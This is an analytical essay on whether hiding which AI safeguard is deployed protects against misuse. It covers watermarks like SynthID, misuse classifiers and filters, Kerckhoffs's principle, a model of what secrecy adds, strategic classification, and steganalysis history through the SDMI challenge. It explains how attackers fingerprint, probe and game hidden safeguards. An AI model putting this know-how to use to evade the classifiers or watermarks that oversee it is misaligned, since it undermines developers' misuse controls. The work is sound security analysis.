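# Does Secrecy About Which AI Safeguard Is Deployed Provide Real Protection?

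## Safeguards, secrets and what an attacker can learn

An AI safeguard is any mechanism that a developer adds to an AI system to prevent, detect or trace misuse. Most large chatbots and image generators have several, and their developers often do not say which ones or how they work. They keep this secret partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe that a person who does not know which safeguards are in place should have more trouble getting around them. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) find this belief throughout current arguments about openness in AI, and note that computer security specialists have debated it for decades. The debate goes back to military ciphers, which are also the source of most of the terms used to discuss how much protection secrecy provides.

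The safeguards that matter most here are watermarks, classifiers and filters.

A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual mark that a developer places in AI output so that a detector can recognise it later. For example, someone who wants to know whether a photograph is real can upload it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, Gemini then checks the file for SynthID, the company's own watermark, and tells the user if it finds one. Policy documents use the word more loosely, and *AI Watermarking* (2026) attributes a good deal of confusion to the term's multiple meanings. Here, it refers to imperceptible marks, which an algorithm can read but a person does not easily notice.

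A text watermark sits in the choice of words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability score and then draws one. SynthID's text version adjusts those scores slightly as the model writes, and the pattern of scores across the passage is the watermark. The Decoder reports that a sentence may contain ten or more adjusted scores and a page hundreds. Three sentences can be enough for detection, but longer passages give a more reliable result. Editing weakens the watermark.

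A classifier is a trained model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. A familiar example is a spam filter that learned from many examples of spam and ordinary mail. It scores each new message and sends those above a set threshold to the junk folder. An AI developer can score requests to a chatbot in the same way. A false positive is a harmless message that the classifier flags, and lowering the threshold to catch more harmful messages generally produces more false positives.

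A filter blocks material that matches a fixed rule, a word list or a list of content fingerprints. For example, the chat window of an online game runs a filter when it turns swear words into asterisks. Content fingerprints are short codes computed from known material, so a filter can recognize a copy of a listed picture by its code. A person writes the rule or compiles the list, and the filter does not learn from examples.

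### Four separate secrets

A developer who keeps a safeguard secret may be hiding one or more of four things: that the safeguard exists, its design, its key or thresholds, and its verdict on a particular request, answer or file. A key is a short secret value that the owner can replace if it leaks, without changing the design. Design secrecy means hiding which mechanism is in use or how it works.

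SynthID's text watermark shows that a safeguard's existence and design can be public while its key stays secret. Google announced that Gemini uses the watermark, and Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* and released the code. Other developers can build the tool into their own systems and "introduce their own private key", as Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind put it in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Under the instructions quoted in Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*, developers should store each watermark configuration "securely and privately", because anyone who has it can easily copy the watermark. Whoever runs the detector also decides who sees its verdict. A company could show it to every user who asks, or check texts in the background and tell nobody.

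A developer could also do the reverse and keep a watermark's existence secret while its design is public, by using a published method with a key of its own without disclosing the watermark. Whether outsiders could discover the watermark depends on the method. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the strongest case exactly. A watermark is "undetectable" if no efficient program can tell the marked model from the unmarked one without the key, even if the program can ask as many questions as it has time for and choose each one based on earlier answers. More precisely, the probability that the program answers "marked" when it faces the marked model must differ only negligibly from the probability that it gives the same answer when it faces the original. "Negligibly" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter, a number that governs the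 key's length, as that parameter grows.

A developer can choose separately which of the four to hide, but disclosing one can still leak information about another. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that letting outsiders check for a watermark also gives them information that helps them remove or forge it. In this case, making the verdict public weakens the secrecy of the key or detector. A silent safeguard, by contrast, acts without telling the user. If a chatbot gives a vaguer answer to a suspicious question without saying so, its verdict stays hidden even if the developer has published a full description of the mechanism.

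### "The enemy knows the system"

In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule that still guides thinking about design secrecy. His *La cryptographie militaire*, which dealt with armies' telegraph traffic, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third was that correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

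He used "secrecy" to mean secrecy of the material part of the system, such as tables, codebooks and devices, and expressly excluded the key. His objection was practical, since an army has to give its codebook to many officers and may lose it in any engagement in which one of them takes part. He granted that almost any ingenious scheme would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short while, but not for many commanders who must use it for an unlimited time. He wanted a cipher that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

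*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the stricter modern statement, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Petitcolas adds that each secret in any security system is a place where the system can break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the principle its best-known form: "We shall assume that the enemy knows the system being used." Later writers shortened this to "the enemy knows the system", or Shannon's maxim. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He answered that "one must expect his system to be found out eventually", and that the theory can treat an unknown design as part of the key. If a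 codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type is the first part of the key and the setting for that type is the rest.

Keeping secret which of a few known designs is in use gives an attacker few possibilities to consider. A choice among three types is a key element with three possible values, whereas a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If an AI developer picks one of a dozen published watermarking methods and hides the choice, Shannon's approach would treat that choice as a key with twelve values. An original, unpublished design is harder to count because an outsider has no list to choose from, and for that case Shannon returned to his first answer.

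Shannon's theory covers only ciphers, where the enemy can see that there is a message but cannot read it. He set aside what he called concealment systems, such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of the message. Hiding messages inside ordinary-looking data is called steganography, and detecting them is called steganalysis. An imperceptible watermark is closer to invisible ink than to a cipher, so Shannon's mathematics does not apply to it directly, although his warning about eventual discovery might.

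The practice that Kerckhoffs and Shannon warned against is now called security through obscurity. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as trying to maintain or increase a system's security by keeping the design or construction of a security mechanism secret. That includes using secrecy as an extra layer on top of a strong mechanism. MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, covers only mechanisms that depend so heavily on obscurity that knowing their algorithm or key data is enough to defeat them. MITRE accepts obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth", which means stacking several protections, because it makes more work for an attacker. Hall and colleagues similarly distinguish obscurity as the main protection from obscurity as one measure among many. Most AI developers who stay silent about their safeguards would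 presumably say that secrecy is only one of their measures, but whether that is true depends on how much protection remains once the design is known.

### Why a trained classifier fits badly

With a good cipher, only the key has to stay secret. A trained classifier usually has no equivalent of a key. It consists of an architecture, often a standard one, and weights, the many numbers set by training that turn an input into a score. The weights are both the design, because they determine what the classifier flags, and the secret, because anyone with a copy can test inputs against it in private for as long as they like. This fits what Shannon called a "degenerate" system, one with only one key, which he said has no secrecy because anyone who knows the system knows all there is to know.

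If a model's weights are treated as a very long key, they are a poor one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, sets two conditions for a legitimate secret. Its owner must be able to generate a new one efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about the secret. Replacing leaked weights means training and testing another model, which may share the old one's blind spots. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists attacks of this kind on classifiers, in which an attacker builds a deceptive input on one model and uses it against another. Weights also do poorly on the second condition, because users can learn a little about what the weights do from every verdict they see.

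Researchers have tried to give classifiers a secret key, as in cryptography. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a secret key to control how a public algorithm transforms each image before it reaches the classifier. But the classifier has to be trained on images transformed with that key, so changing the key means retraining the model, which is much more work than memorising a new password.

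Some watermarks have the same problem. Their detector can be a trained network with no separate key, which spares the developer from having to generate, distribute, store or rotate keys. *Position* (2026), on watermarks for three-dimensional scenes, acknowledges this advantage but rejects the design because protection then depends on keeping the detector confidential, and an attacker may obtain leaked weights or approximate the detector through repeated use. Whether a watermark follows Kerckhoffs's principle therefore depends on its design. SynthID's text version does, with its published design and private key, but a keyless detector does not. Most filters also lack a key. A word list is easy to change, but anyone who has read the current one knows exactly what it will miss.

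### Informed and uninformed attackers

An informed attacker knows which mechanism is deployed and how it works, but not its key. An uninformed attacker does not know which mechanism is deployed. Neither term exactly matches the usual labels in machine learning. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, black-box attacks, which assume little or none, and a range of gray-box attacks in between. An informed attacker is generally gray-box, but closer to white-box when there is no key to withhold. Carlini and colleagues also describe a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is not aware that any defence exists, and regard stopping such an attacker as the bare minimum for a defence. Uninformed attackers may know more than that, and may well suspect a watermark or a classifier without knowing which is deployed.

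Knowledge is also different from access. NIST lists query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, as a separate capability, and anyone with a chatbot account has some of it. An uninformed attacker can therefore try to become informed by fingerprinting, which means working out which mechanism is in use from the traces it leaves. (This is different from the content fingerprints in a filter.) Kerckhoffs described an early case. A transposition cipher shuffles the letters of a message without changing them, so E remains the most common letter in a French text. A codebreaker sees this immediately and can tell which method the sender used. Kerckhoffs wrote that the rest is a matter of trial and error.

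Fingerprinting by probing is only one way a design can become known. The developer may publish it in a paper, a patent or a document that a regulator requires, or somebody may leak it. If the mechanism runs on the user's own phone or computer, a patient person can take the software apart. MITRE calls reverse engineering "a highly successful discipline" and says it is affordable for motivated attackers. Shirey advises assuming that widely distributed cryptographic devices will sooner or later be lost or stolen and their algorithms reconstructed. A classifier on a company's own servers is safer from reverse engineering, though not from leaks or probing. A watermark is more exposed than its hosting suggests, because users receive marked output every time they use the product.

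Security engineers usually deal with all this by assumption. Carlini and colleagues tell anyone who tests a defence to suppose that the attacker knows its inner workings, and as a rule for testing that is cautious and sensible. It does not measure how many real attackers find out, or what they gain when they do. Those are empirical matters, and a little arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *p* be the share of attackers who identify the mechanism although the developer has kept it secret, *I* the success rate of informed attackers and *U* the success rate of uninformed ones. If the developer publishes the design, attackers succeed at rate *I*. If the developer hides it, they succeed at rate *pI* + (1 − *p*)*U*. The difference, which is what design secrecy adds, is

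(1 − *p*) × (*I* − *U*).

In a hypothetical case where informed attackers succeed 80% of the time, uninformed ones succeed 30% of the time, and half of all attackers identify the mechanism, secrecy lowers the overall success rate from 80% to 55%. This calculation is crude because it ignores the time and money attackers spend identifying the mechanism, and it treats an attacker who guesses wrong like one who has no idea. But it shows that secrecy protects very little if nearly all attackers identify the mechanism or if knowing it barely helps them. Evaluating secrecy therefore requires measuring both how often outsiders identify the mechanism and how much that helps them.

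## What security theory says about hiding a design

Computer security specialists have long advised against relying on a secret design. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave this advice its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of open design extends Kerckhoffs's rule from ciphers to computer systems. Under this principle, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is adequate for their needs. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. NIST's *Guide to General Server Security* (2008) repeats that security should not depend on "the secrecy of the implementation or its components".

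The same guide tells administrators to hide which software their servers run. This is consistent with its other advice because NIST objects only to depending on secrecy. It is harder to determine whether keeping a design secret hinders attackers more than it hinders the owner.

### What secrecy costs the defender

An exposed design is harder to replace than an exposed key, and the developer may not know it needs replacing. CERIAS, an information security centre at Purdue University, describes an attacker who works out a secret algorithm and tells nobody. She can exploit it for as long as its owner believes it is still secret.

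Secrecy also keeps away people who would have found and reported flaws. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding vulnerabilities makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. They were writing about known flaws, but a hidden design can also contain flaws that its developer has missed. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw is a vulnerability whether or not anyone has published an attack on it. They also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caution that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly.

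Users may trust a product that no outsider has tested. Schneier recalled that software companies used to deny that their products had bugs, and that customers who knew no better believed them. Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from personal data. Some organisations treated proposed techniques as permission to publish sensitive datasets, and took the risk seriously only after researchers had re-identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released.

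These arguments rested on experience rather than proof until *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) modeled one of them mathematically. In the simplest version of the model, two hackers each choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs an amount *k*. The first to find a flaw in a system wins it. An honest hacker reports the flaw so that the owner can fix it, while a malicious one earns more by exploiting or selling it. A hacker has reason to choose the closed system only if the chance of winning there is higher by at least *k* divided by the reward.

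Suppose, for illustration, that examining the closed system costs 1, and that a flaw is worth 2 to an honest hacker and 10 to a malicious one. The honest hacker will choose the closed system only if the chance of winning is at least 50 percentage points higher there, while the malicious hacker needs an advantage of only 10 points. Closed systems therefore attract a larger share of malicious hackers, and malicious hackers are more likely to find their flaws first. Park and Park prove similar results for many hackers and many systems.

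Their model also shows where secrecy might work. In the two-hacker game, if *k* is more than half of what a malicious hacker stands to gain, secrecy may deter both kinds of hacker by making the closed system not worth their time. In the larger games, a closed system is more likely overall than an open one to fall to a malicious hacker only when there are enough hackers. Park and Park think this condition is realistic. If five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1%.

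Two assumptions limit what the result implies for AI safeguards. The first is that the owner benefits when an honest hacker finds a flaw, because the owner can fix it. This is truer of ordinary software than of a trained classifier. The second is that being "open" includes publishing the design, promising not to sue researchers, and paying them for reports. An AI developer could do the last two while keeping its classifier's design secret.

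### What secrecy costs the attacker

Hall and colleagues, critics of obscurity, concede that the intuition behind it is "in a technical sense correct". If a developer builds the best protection available and does not describe it, attackers must first find out how it works. CERIAS defends secrecy on similar grounds, saying that the goals of security include increasing an opponent's work and making an attack easier to notice while it is under way. Having to probe for information may make an attacker easier to notice.

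Many servers send anyone who connects a banner, a line of text that includes the server's software and version. NIST recommends removing this information from internet-facing servers if possible. It expects the change to deter novices and some malicious software, but not skilled attackers, who can identify the server in other ways. The benefit of secrecy therefore depends on who is attacking, and an AI developer worried mainly about casual misuse could gain something from a secret that would barely slow down a professional.

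Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, explains why a secret design is harder to keep than a secret key, even though a computer stores both as strings of bits. Encrypted data only has to be unreadable without the key, while a disguised program has to be unreadable and still work. Theorists have proved that some programs cannot work without revealing their original code. This helps explain why safeguards that run on users' own devices are so exposed to reverse engineering.

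Pavlovic also describes a case where obscurity is useful for a while. A film studio encrypts its DVDs to prevent copying, but each disc has to carry the key to be playable, so the protection depends on hiding the key somewhere on the disc. A sophisticated attacker can find it, but most viewers can't. When somebody works out the scheme, the industry changes it or takes the distributors of copying software to court. Pavlovic calls this kind of security "an ongoing process". An AI developer could likewise use secrecy to buy time, provided it notices when the secret is out and has a replacement ready.

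An attacker who has read the whole design must still invent an attack. Pavlovic proposes measuring the difficulty of doing so separately from secrecy. For a system *S* and an attack *A*, he defines the logical distance *D*(*S*, *A*) as the running time of the fastest among the shortest programs that turn the code of *S* into the code of *A*. He would like systems for which *D*(*S*, *A*) is large and *D*(*A*, *S*) is small, so that attacks are hard to derive from the system but improvements to the system are easy to derive from an attack. He leaves building such systems to future work. If someone built one, publishing its design would do little harm.

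### First attempts and repeated attempts

The American law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each side of this debate is right. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, concluded that both sayings are often wrong. His model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The combinations give four situations:

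| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

An army gains little from publishing its defences because it can train its soldiers in private and order them to make changes. The makers of widely used software cannot give their users orders, and they cannot tell millions of users about a repair without also telling attackers. Publishing the design may also let outside programmers improve the product. Like an army, an AI company that runs a classifier on its own servers can update it without telling anyone, but it may still need outside experts to find the flaws.

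How much disclosure helps attackers depends largely on what they can learn without it. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it and may tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers have only one attempt, learn nothing from it and cannot communicate. In computing, they can often try again very easily. Swire cited reports that US military systems came under attack more than 10,000 times a month.

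He applied the same reasoning to a program that a hacker could attack by twelve routes, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. Someone who has only one copy and needs it to keep working would be foolish to experiment, but someone with many copies can try each route in turn and then post the answer online, as video game players do with secrets and cheats.

Swire suggested that a defender could fill in old pits and dig new ones unpredictably, so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date. He also made an exception for hidden cameras, because a burglar can walk past one many times without learning that it is there, whereas attackers discover a pit when somebody falls in. By the same logic, a user learns more from a classifier that visibly refuses a request than from a safeguard that only records the request for later review.

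Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected that attackers can run any program as often as they like. Swire replied, in a passage quoted in a mailing-list message from Aitel (2004), that attackers may not have continuous access to software that runs on somebody else's system. That exception applies to most commercial chatbots. Their developers can make repeated attempts harder by limiting requests or closing suspicious accounts, but they cannot easily stop people from opening new accounts or sharing what they learn.

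### Applying the tradition to AI

Hall and colleagues draw several lessons for AI from the history of computer security. Developers should say precisely what their systems do and do not protect against, invite outsiders to look for flaws, and give them a clear procedure for reporting what they find. Because ordinary users cannot judge these systems and often cannot avoid them, the public also needs institutions that can check them on its behalf, as it has in medicine and civil engineering. None of this obliges a developer to publish every detail. Hall and colleagues note, however, that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools currently forbid or discourage the research that would reveal weaknesses.

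They also identify a problem that they think has no good parallel in computer security. Developers train many AI systems to score well on a measure that only approximates what they want, and people who know the measure can game it. Disclosure can therefore make a system less useful even if it has no flaw in the usual sense. A classifier that screens requests has this problem because its score is only an estimate of whether a request is harmful. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for such a classifier than for a cipher, at least if secrecy does prevent gaming.

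### People who have to guess the rule

Research on strategic classification studies this kind of gaming, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. For example, loan applicants may open extra credit card accounts because they think it will help them get approved. Earlier researchers assumed that applicants knew the bank's rule, and designed classifiers that would still work when applicants adapted to it. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if a bank uses one of these robust classifiers but keeps it secret.

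In the model, applicants who don't know the lending rule look at who else got a loan, guess the rule and adapt to their guess. Something similar happened in Germany, where volunteers donated their data to help reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring algorithm.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting change in the bank's accuracy the price of opacity. Let *f* be the bank's classifier and *g* the applicants' guess at it. Let err(*f*, *g*) be the share of applicants whom the bank misjudges when they adapt to *g*, and err(*f*, *f*) the share whom it misjudges when they know the real rule. Then

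price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*).

A positive price means that the bank makes more mistakes by hiding its classifier than it would by publishing it.

A simplified example, based on the setting of their synthetic experiment, shows how a small error in the guess can have a large effect. Applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and applicants with an initial score of 0 or more will repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to two points before the effort outweighs the benefit of the loan. The bank knows this and sets its threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, everyone who will repay can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

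Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants think it is 1.8. The guess is wrong only for scores between 1.8 and 2, which about 1.3% of applicants have. But everyone who starts between 0 and 1.8 raises their score only to 1.8, and those who start between 1.8 and 2 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank mistakenly rejects both groups, which make up about 48% of all applicants. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants think the threshold is 2.2, only those between 0 and 0.2, about 8%, wrongly conclude that it is out of reach and give up.

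Ghalme and colleagues also prove that the price of opacity is positive if the "enlargement set" is a share of the population more than twice the bank's error rate under openness, or 2 × err(*f*, *f*). This set contains everyone whose result depends on whether applicants know the rule or guess it. For each member, secrecy either corrects a mistake or creates one, and it cannot correct more mistakes than the bank would have made under openness. If that error rate is 5% and the set is 12% of the population, secrecy corrects mistakes for at most 5% of the population and creates mistakes for at least 7%. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so the price can also be positive when the set is smaller.

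Secrecy can also improve the bank's accuracy, as it did in a simulation with scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves, however many examples the applicants saw. It had the opposite effect when Ghalme and colleagues simulated how applicants would change details, such as the amount they asked for, in 20,222 real loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few examples, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. Because the applicants' changes were simulated, these figures show only what could happen to a lender.

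In the model, everyone in the enlargement set would get a loan if the rule were public but is refused one when it is secret. Hiding the rule therefore never helps an unqualified applicant, and it stops some who would have gamed a public rule. The harm comes from refusing loans to people who would have repaid. For an AI classifier, the equivalent would be fewer successful attackers and more false positives. The price of opacity weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a developer screening for instructions to build a weapon might accept many false positives to stop one attacker. The comparison is also imprecise because most people with harmless requests do not study a classifier before they type. So the model undermines the claim that secrecy prevents gaming, but it does not show that secrecy would make a misuse classifier worse at stopping attackers.

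According to Ghalme and colleagues, the problem arises because hiding the rule leaves the bank unable to predict how applicants will respond to it. If the bank knew what applicants would guess, it could train its classifier accordingly. An AI developer might get some of that knowledge by studying real attempts to get past its safeguards.

### A worked example

Theory gives reasons why secrecy might help or hurt, but the size of the effect depends on numbers that it cannot supply. As an illustration, suppose that informed attackers succeed 90% of the time and uninformed attackers 40%. With *p* again standing for the share of attackers who identify the hidden design, the overall success rate is

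0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*).

The rate is 50% if one attacker in five identifies the design, 80% if four in five do, and 90% if all of them do, which is the same as if the design were published. Secrecy therefore lowers the rate by 40 percentage points in the first case, 10 in the second and none in the third.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this formula. Fingerprinting experiments can estimate *p*, at least for the methods and mechanisms they test. Experiments in which informed and uninformed attackers target the same safeguard can measure the gap between 90% and 40%. Tests of safeguards with a public design give only the informed rate. Historical cases show how long secrets have lasted, although secrets that nobody has discovered can't be studied. Company documents and laws show what developers hide, which determines whether the formula applies.

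The formula also assumes that each attacker makes only one attempt. If an uninformed attacker can make five attempts, each with an independent 40% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 92% of the time. An informed attacker with five attempts will almost always succeed, so the advantage of secrecy shrinks from 50 points to about 8. Real attempts are not independent. A method that failed once may well fail again, but an attacker can also learn from failure.

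Attackers who share what they find raise *p* for everyone. Suppose that each of twenty attackers has an independent 5% chance of identifying the design. The chance that at least one of them does is about 64%, and a single public post could then inform the rest. The developer would therefore have to keep the design secret even from the most capable attacker who is willing to share it.

Finally, the formula uses the same success rate for informed attackers whether or not the developer has published the design, but outside review could lower that rate. If publication led to repairs that cut it from 90% to 60%, the overall success rate would be 60% with openness and still 0.4 + 0.5*p* with secrecy. Openness would then be safer whenever more than 40% of attackers could identify the hidden design. It is difficult to measure how much review improves a safeguard. Park and Park found no rigorous empirical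 study of the arguments against obscurity, and suggest that this may be partly because researchers cannot easily establish what would have happened to a closed system if its owner had opened it.

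## What the history of steganalysis shows

Steganalysts, who look for hidden messages, have spent decades working out which mechanism produced a given file. Their field has also held public contests in which the organisers kept a watermark's design secret and invited outsiders to remove it. This history offers evidence about both unknowns in the formula for what secrecy adds: how often outsiders identify a hidden mechanism, and how much identifying it helps them.

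### The prisoners' problem

Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, trace the scientific study of steganography to the "prisoners' problem", which the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. The warden, Willie, reads all their messages and will put them in solitary confinement if he notices an encrypted one, so they have to hide any encrypted message inside an innocent-looking one. Simmons had in mind a real problem that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report facts such as the number of missiles but not their location, and each had to consider whether the other's equipment could secretly transmit more than it was supposed to.

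In the standard version of the problem, the warden knows which hiding method the prisoners use and lacks only their key. Researchers in this field thus adopted Kerckhoffs's principle from the start, but companies that sold hidden copyright marks often did not. Anderson and Petitcolas complained that many of these companies kept their mechanisms under non-disclosure agreements, sometimes citing a pending patent. They found this especially odd for a mark meant to serve as evidence, since hostile expert witnesses could be expected to look for flaws in its mechanism in open court.

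Anderson and Petitcolas also noted that steganography had no equivalent of Shannon's theory of ciphers. In the same year the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that became a foundation for one. Let *P*<sub>C</sub> be the probability distribution of ordinary files, called covers, and *P*<sub>S</sub> the distribution of files that contain a hidden message. Cachin measured the gap between them by their relative entropy:

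*D*(*P*<sub>C</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>S</sub>) = Σ *P*<sub>C</sub>(*x*) log₂ [*P*<sub>C</sub>(*x*) / *P*<sub>S</sub>(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible files *x*. This is the average amount of evidence, in bits, that an ordinary file gives of being ordinary. A hiding system is ε-secure if the gap is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

The gap limits how well any warden can detect hidden messages, however much computing power he has. A warden who never accuses an innocent file must miss at least a fraction 2<sup>−ε</sup> of the files that contain messages, which is 93% when ε is 0.1 and half when ε is 1.

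Small differences add up, however. Suppose that 55% of the pixels in ordinary pictures have an even brightness value, that pixels are independent of each other, and that hiding a message makes even and odd values equally common. Each pixel then contributes only about 0.007 bits to the gap. But a thousand pixels contribute about 7 bits, and the share that the warden is bound to miss falls below 1%. (Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so the sums for real pictures are harder.)

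Cachin's bound holds even for a warden who knows the method and can work out *P*<sub>S</sub>. A warden who doesn't know the method has to guess what an altered file would look like, but the early history of steganalysis suggests that this was often easy.

### Traces of particular methods

A computer stores the brightness of each pixel as a binary number, and changing the last digit makes no visible difference. Many 1990s programs for hiding messages in images overwrote those last digits with the digits of the message. Their programmers wrongly assumed that the last digits of a photograph are random noise. If you display only the last digits, you can often make out the scene, except where a message has replaced it with an even speckle. By 1999 researchers had found this weakness in several popular programs, including EzStego, Jsteg, Steganos and S-Tools.

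They also had a statistical test for overwriting, the chi-square attack, which doesn't require anyone to look at the picture. Overwriting the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness can turn 100 into 101 or 101 into 100, but it can't turn either into 102. Suppose an ordinary picture has 900 pixels of brightness 100 and 600 of brightness 101. After a message has filled the whole picture, each value will have about 750. The test checks whether such pairs are suspiciously equal across the picture. Only overwriting produces this pattern, so a warden who finds it learns both that there is a message and how the sender hid it.

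Some designers responded by skipping certain groups of pixels to preserve the tell-tale counts. Böhme and Westfeld showed in *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* that this backfired. They built a test around the preserved counts, and it detected the pixel-skipping method more reliably than the chi-square attack detected plain overwriting with the same message scattered over the whole image. Skipping pixels also reduced how much data an image could hold.

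A program called F5 avoided the chi-square attack in another way. A JPEG file stores each eight-by-eight block of pixels as a set of numbers, and F5 moves some of those numbers towards zero instead of overwriting their last digits. This leaves too many zeros, but a warden who has only the altered picture does not know how many there should be. In 2002 Jessica Fridrich, Miroslav Goljan and D. Hogea found a way to estimate the right number. They cropped the altered picture by a few pixels, so that the new blocks no longer lined up with the old ones, and compressed it again. The result had nearly the same statistics as the picture before F5 changed it, so comparing its zeros with those in the altered picture showed that there was a message and roughly how long it was.

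A targeted detector is built for one hiding method. Binghamton University, where Fridrich worked, offered a collection of these detectors for download, with separate programs for F5, J-Steg and Invisible Secrets Pro. A warden who does not know which of a dozen known methods the prisoners used can run all twelve detectors.

The extra runs take time and also reduce accuracy. If each of twelve detectors wrongly flags 1% of innocent pictures, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 11%. The warden can require stronger evidence before each detector flags a picture, but will then miss more messages. So hiding the choice of method gave the prisoners some protection, though much less than a good key would have.

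### Detectors that name the method

Researchers build a universal detector, also called a blind detector, by training a classifier on many measurements of ordinary pictures and of pictures altered by various programs. The detector may catch a method its makers have never seen if that method disturbs the same measurements, but it is generally less accurate than a good targeted detector, which looks for the trace of one method.

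The next step was a classifier with more than two possible answers. Rodriguez and Peterson's *Steganography Detection Using Multi-Class Classification* explains that a forensic investigator who suspects a hidden message needs to know which program hid it before trying to extract it. Their system looked for the "stego fingerprint" of five tools: F5, JSteg, Model-Based Embedding, OutGuess and StegHide. The tools embed data in very different ways, which makes their fingerprints easier to tell apart.

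Fridrich's group built the best-known detectors of this kind in 2007 and 2008. The 2007 version took 274 measurements of each JPEG and sorted altered pictures by which of six hiding algorithms had been used. Its successor was meant as a practical forensic tool, and it had to handle JPEGs that had been edited and saved again, which investigators often encounter. The second compression leaves traces that a detector can mistake for a hidden message or for the work of a different hiding program. The group therefore trained one bank of classifiers for pictures compressed once and another for pictures compressed twice. Both versions did better on long messages, because short ones change too little of the picture to leave clear traces.

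These detectors are the closest historical equivalent to an outsider working out which published watermark an AI developer has chosen. They had the advantage of a closed list of programs, and the researchers had copies of them all and could make as many training examples as they liked. If a picture comes from a program that is not on the list, such a classifier can only label it as containing no hidden message or attribute it to the wrong program. An unpublished design therefore has some protection from this kind of identification that a secret choice among published designs lacks. The two watermark contests tested whether that protection lasts when people study a single unknown design closely.

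### The SDMI music challenge

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium that wanted to prevent music piracy, invited the public to break four watermarks and two other security technologies. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001), a paper by researchers at Princeton and Rice, SDMI gave entrants no documentation of how the technologies worked and no direct access to the software that embedded or detected the marks. Entrants had about three weeks to work with sample recordings, including the same music with and without a mark, and an online checker to which they could submit attempts.

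The team first worked out what each watermark was. By comparing a marked recording with its unmarked version, they found that one of the four systems added very short, faint echoes. Anderson and Petitcolas had described this technique, called "echo hiding", two years before the challenge. In their example, a delay of half a millisecond stands for a 0 and a delay of one millisecond for a 1.

Once the team knew what to search for, they looked through public patents and found one held by Aris, a company that later became part of the watermarking firm Verance. The patent appeared to describe the same scheme as a variant of its main invention. It added little to what the team had already worked out, but it confirmed that they were right and pointed to the probable maker. The secret was therefore partly public before the contest started, though someone who had not yet noticed the echoes would have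 struggled to find the right patent among the many on audio. According to the team, the online checker accepted their attacks on all four watermarks.

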